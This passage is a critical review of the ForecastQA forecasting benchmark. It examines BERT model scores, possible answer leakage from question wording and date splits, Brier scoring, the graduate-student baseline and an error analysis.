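The best model beat the closed-book one by 2.5 points, or about 27 of the 1,092 test questions. Some of that gain may come from the best model's extra components rather than from the news. Adding articles without changing the model raised scores by 1.5 points for BERT-large and 0.7 for the smaller BERT-base. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The closed-book figure may also be half a point too high, because BERT-large's separate scores, 67.3 percent on yes-no questions and 45.4 percent on multiple choice, average about 57.1.

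Jin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of forecasting. In their view, a model needs context to answer these questions, but retrieval often supplies the wrong articles, and the model misreads some of the right ones.

That may explain why the articles helped so little, but it doesn't explain why BERT-large scored 20 points above chance without them. Some of that gain is legitimate, since BERT's training text contains a fair amount of information about the world up to 2018. But the wording of the questions and the answer choices may also give answers away, a problem Paleka and colleagues later found in machine-written questions.

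Without articles, BERT-base was right on 69.5 percent of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 62.9 percent of those whose answer was "no". Jin and colleagues correctly concluded that the model had no strong bias towards either answer, but the results also mean that it could often tell the two kinds of question apart just by reading them. In the first version, the team had encouraged workers to write one question of each kind from every article. To write a "no" question, a worker had to make up something that did not happen, and made-up events may sound less likely.

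Without articles, an older model called ESIM matched BERT-large on multiple choice at 45.8 percent, though it starts with much less general knowledge. When the team trained closed-book BERT-base on growing numbers of questions, its accuracy kept rising, and they estimated that it would reach 70 percent with 100,000 questions. That many examples would teach a model a lot about how crowd workers write questions.

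The training questions would also give a model some news from 2019. Zou and colleagues point out that if a dataset is split at random, a training question can come from a later date than a related test question. A model trained on a question about whether President Biden will pass a stimulus bill has learned who won the 2020 election. Zou and colleagues therefore trained on questions from before mid-2021 and tested on later ones. Jin and colleagues do not report splitting ForecastQA by date, so a training question from October 2019 may have helped a model answer a test question from August.

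Zou and colleagues built another dataset, Autocast, from tournament questions that experienced forecasters wrote before the event. Without articles, T5, a Google language model from 2019, got 26.8 percent of Autocast's multiple-choice questions right, where guessing gives 22.1. A version of the same size that read ten articles got 35.8 percent. On yes-no questions, the articles raised accuracy from 60.0 to 65.4 percent. So the closed-book model did little better than guessing on multiple choice, and the news helped much more than it did on ForecastQA. The comparison is rough, because Autocast had far fewer questions to learn from, but clues in ForecastQA's questions probably account for a good part of its closed-book score.

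### When the model could read the answer

To check that the questions were answerable, the team replaced the retrieved articles with the gold article. BERT-base scored 54.7 percent with the question alone, 76.9 percent with the gold article, and 84.4 percent with only the evidence sentence.

This is good evidence that the answers to most questions follow from the articles behind them. The test doesn't measure whether anyone could have forecast those answers or whether they were still unknown at the timestamp, so a question about Coco Gauff's age would easily pass.

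BERT's input limit may partly explain the gap between the results with the gold article and those with the evidence sentence. Gold articles average about 720 tokens, but BERT can process only 512, including the question, so the evidence sentence in a long article could be cut off.

Even with the evidence sentence, the model missed about 170 test questions. It did better on multiple choice (89.5 percent) than on yes-no questions (79.9 percent), although a guess is twice as likely to be right on a yes-no question. The correct choice often appears in the evidence sentence, so the model can find it by matching words, but on a yes-no question it has to judge whether the sentence agrees with the question. That judgment was harder where workers had followed the first version's advice to use a word of opposite meaning instead of "not".

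Other mistakes may come from flaws in the dataset. In the evidence for the question about Xiyue Wang, the student imprisoned in Iran, "he" received ten years in prison in August 2016 but is never named. A reader who sees only that sentence has to assume that it is about Wang. The team did not have people answer the 170 questions using the gold articles. That test could have shown how many questions were defective and how many were merely too hard for BERT.

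### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy counts only which choice the model ranks first. The Brier score also measures how much probability it gives to each choice:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic)²

Here p_ic is the probability the model gives to choice c of question i, y_ic is 1 if that choice is correct and 0 if not, and N is the number of questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. Because the formula counts both "yes" and "no", a yes-no forecast gets twice the score it would in the web-search experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, where a forecast of 50 percent scored 0.25.

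Take the question about what Angela Merkel's government would support with $60 billion. The best model gave 26.8 percent to climate policies, the right answer, 20.5 percent to infrastructure, 24.0 percent to immigration and 28.8 percent to health care. Its score was

(1 − 0.268)² + 0.205² + 0.240² + 0.288² ≈ 0.72

A forecaster who gives each of a question's four choices equal probability scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. The model did slightly better than that here, although its answer counts as wrong when scored by accuracy.

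A forecaster who gives every answer equal odds, and so favors no answer, scores 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5, on a yes-no question. On the test set's mix of questions, that forecaster would score about 0.616 overall. Several of the team's models did worse, scoring 0.633 or higher.

Closed-book BERT-large had the best Brier score, a measure designed for forecasts, at 0.543. Giving it articles worsened the score to 0.563, almost entirely because of the yes-no questions. On those, its accuracy rose from 67.3 to 69.2 percent, but its Brier score worsened from 0.447 to 0.483, most likely because it became too confident in its wrong answers. Researchers can often correct overconfidence after training, so the articles may still have contained useful information.

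The results table in *ForecastQA* obscures this because its "random" row has a Brier score of 0.750, which makes every model look better than guessing. That score cannot come from giving each answer equal odds. Picking a probability at random between 0 and 1 for each yes-no question would score about 0.667 on average. The table lists 0.684 for yes-no questions, so the team probably drew its probabilities in a similar way.

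### Seven graduate students

To compare the models with people, the team asked seven computer science graduate students, none of whom had helped write the questions, to answer 150 questions from the test set. They got 71.2 percent right with the same ten articles that the models received, and 79.4 percent when they could search Google for anything published before the timestamp. Both figures are based on majority votes, which are usually more accurate than a single person's answers.

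With 150 questions, the sampling error of the second figure is

√(0.794 × 0.206 / 150) ≈ 0.033

or about 3 points. The students' score on the whole test set could therefore plausibly have been anywhere from 73 to 86 percent.

The students answered questions about 2019 after the fact and might have remembered what happened, so the team asked them to ignore any such knowledge and to skip a question if they could not. On average they skipped 28.3 percent. They presumably skipped the biggest news stories most often, but it is hard to say whether that made the remaining questions easier or harder. Big stories get more coverage in advance, but they are often big because they were surprising. Judging by the scores for the two question types, yes-no questions also made up about 65 percent of the answers in the first test and 51 percent in the second, so the two overall scores are based on somewhat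 different mixes of questions.

Skipping a question helps only when people notice that they already know the answer. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, describe hindsight bias as the tendency to see past events as more predictable once the outcome is known, a finding that goes back to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975. A student who had forgotten Merkel's climate package might still have found "climate policies" the natural choice. GPT, Gemini and Claude models from 2024 also frequently used later information when Liu and colleagues told them to answer as if it were an earlier date.

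Zou and colleagues call ForecastQA's human baseline unrealistic for this reason. Autocast's crowd, which forecast in real time, was right on 92.4 percent of yes-no questions. That figure comes from the last forecast before each question closed, when some outcomes were nearly settled, so it is not a fair target for a model forecasting months ahead.

The 79.4 percent may also be too high, because Google's date filter does not reliably exclude later information. An audit by El Lahib and colleagues found that it let through major later information for 71 percent of questions, though the pages did not always give the answer outright. The students searched only a year or two after the events, when fewer pages would have changed, but some of the 8 points they gained from Google may still have come from reading about the outcome.

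The safer comparison is between the students' 71.2 percent and the best model's 60.1 percent, since both had the same articles. The students did clearly better, but the team never tested them without articles, so their lead may have come from understanding the news better than BERT did or from already knowing more, including about 2019.

### Fifty mistakes

Jin and colleagues also examined 50 of the best model's errors. They attributed 32 percent to a lack of common sense or world knowledge, 28 percent to irrelevant articles, 24 percent to misuse of relevant articles and 8 percent to trouble with numbers. If better retrieval had fixed every error caused by irrelevant articles, accuracy would have risen by about 11 points, to roughly the students' level, though this is a loose estimate because it is based on only 50 errors.

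The first version's analysis attributed 12 percent of errors to ambiguous questions. The later analysis has no such category, although 8 percent of its errors are unaccounted for. Verification may have removed some ambiguous questions between the two analyses, but Zou and colleagues still found many in the finished dataset, and Nako and Jatowt repeat the complaint in *Navigating Tomorrow* (2025).

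Jin and colleagues' explanations of individual errors are not always convincing. For example, they think the model picked health care in the Merkel question because it was given an article about her own health. That may be right, but the model put health care only two points ahead of climate policies, a gap too small to need much explanation.

Another question is whether the New York Giants will defeat the Washington Redskins in October 2019. The expected answer is "yes", but the model gave 85 percent to "no". Jin and colleagues suggest that it relied on an old report of Washington's win in 2018. But the teams did not play each other that October. The Giants had beaten Washington on 29 September, and the worker probably took the month from an article published a few days later. The model's answer was therefore literally correct, yet its Brier score was about 1.45, far worse than the 0.5 for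 equal odds. If the question's timestamp was 1 October, the timestamp rule would also have let the model read reports of the game from 30 September.

If a lack of knowledge caused a third of the errors, a model trained on more text should do better. RoBERTa-large, trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, scored 61.3 percent, compared with 59.1 for BERT-large in the same set-up. The extra 2 points could come from more general knowledge or from outcomes reported in its training text, which ran into 2019. ALBERT-large's training text also overlapped with the questions, but it scored only 50.6 percent and did little better than guessing on multiple choice, so the overlap did not guarantee a good score.

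Nako and Jatowt object that models tested on datasets like this one may already have been trained on text about the events. This criticism is fair for the RoBERTa and ALBERT results but not for the main results, which came from older models.
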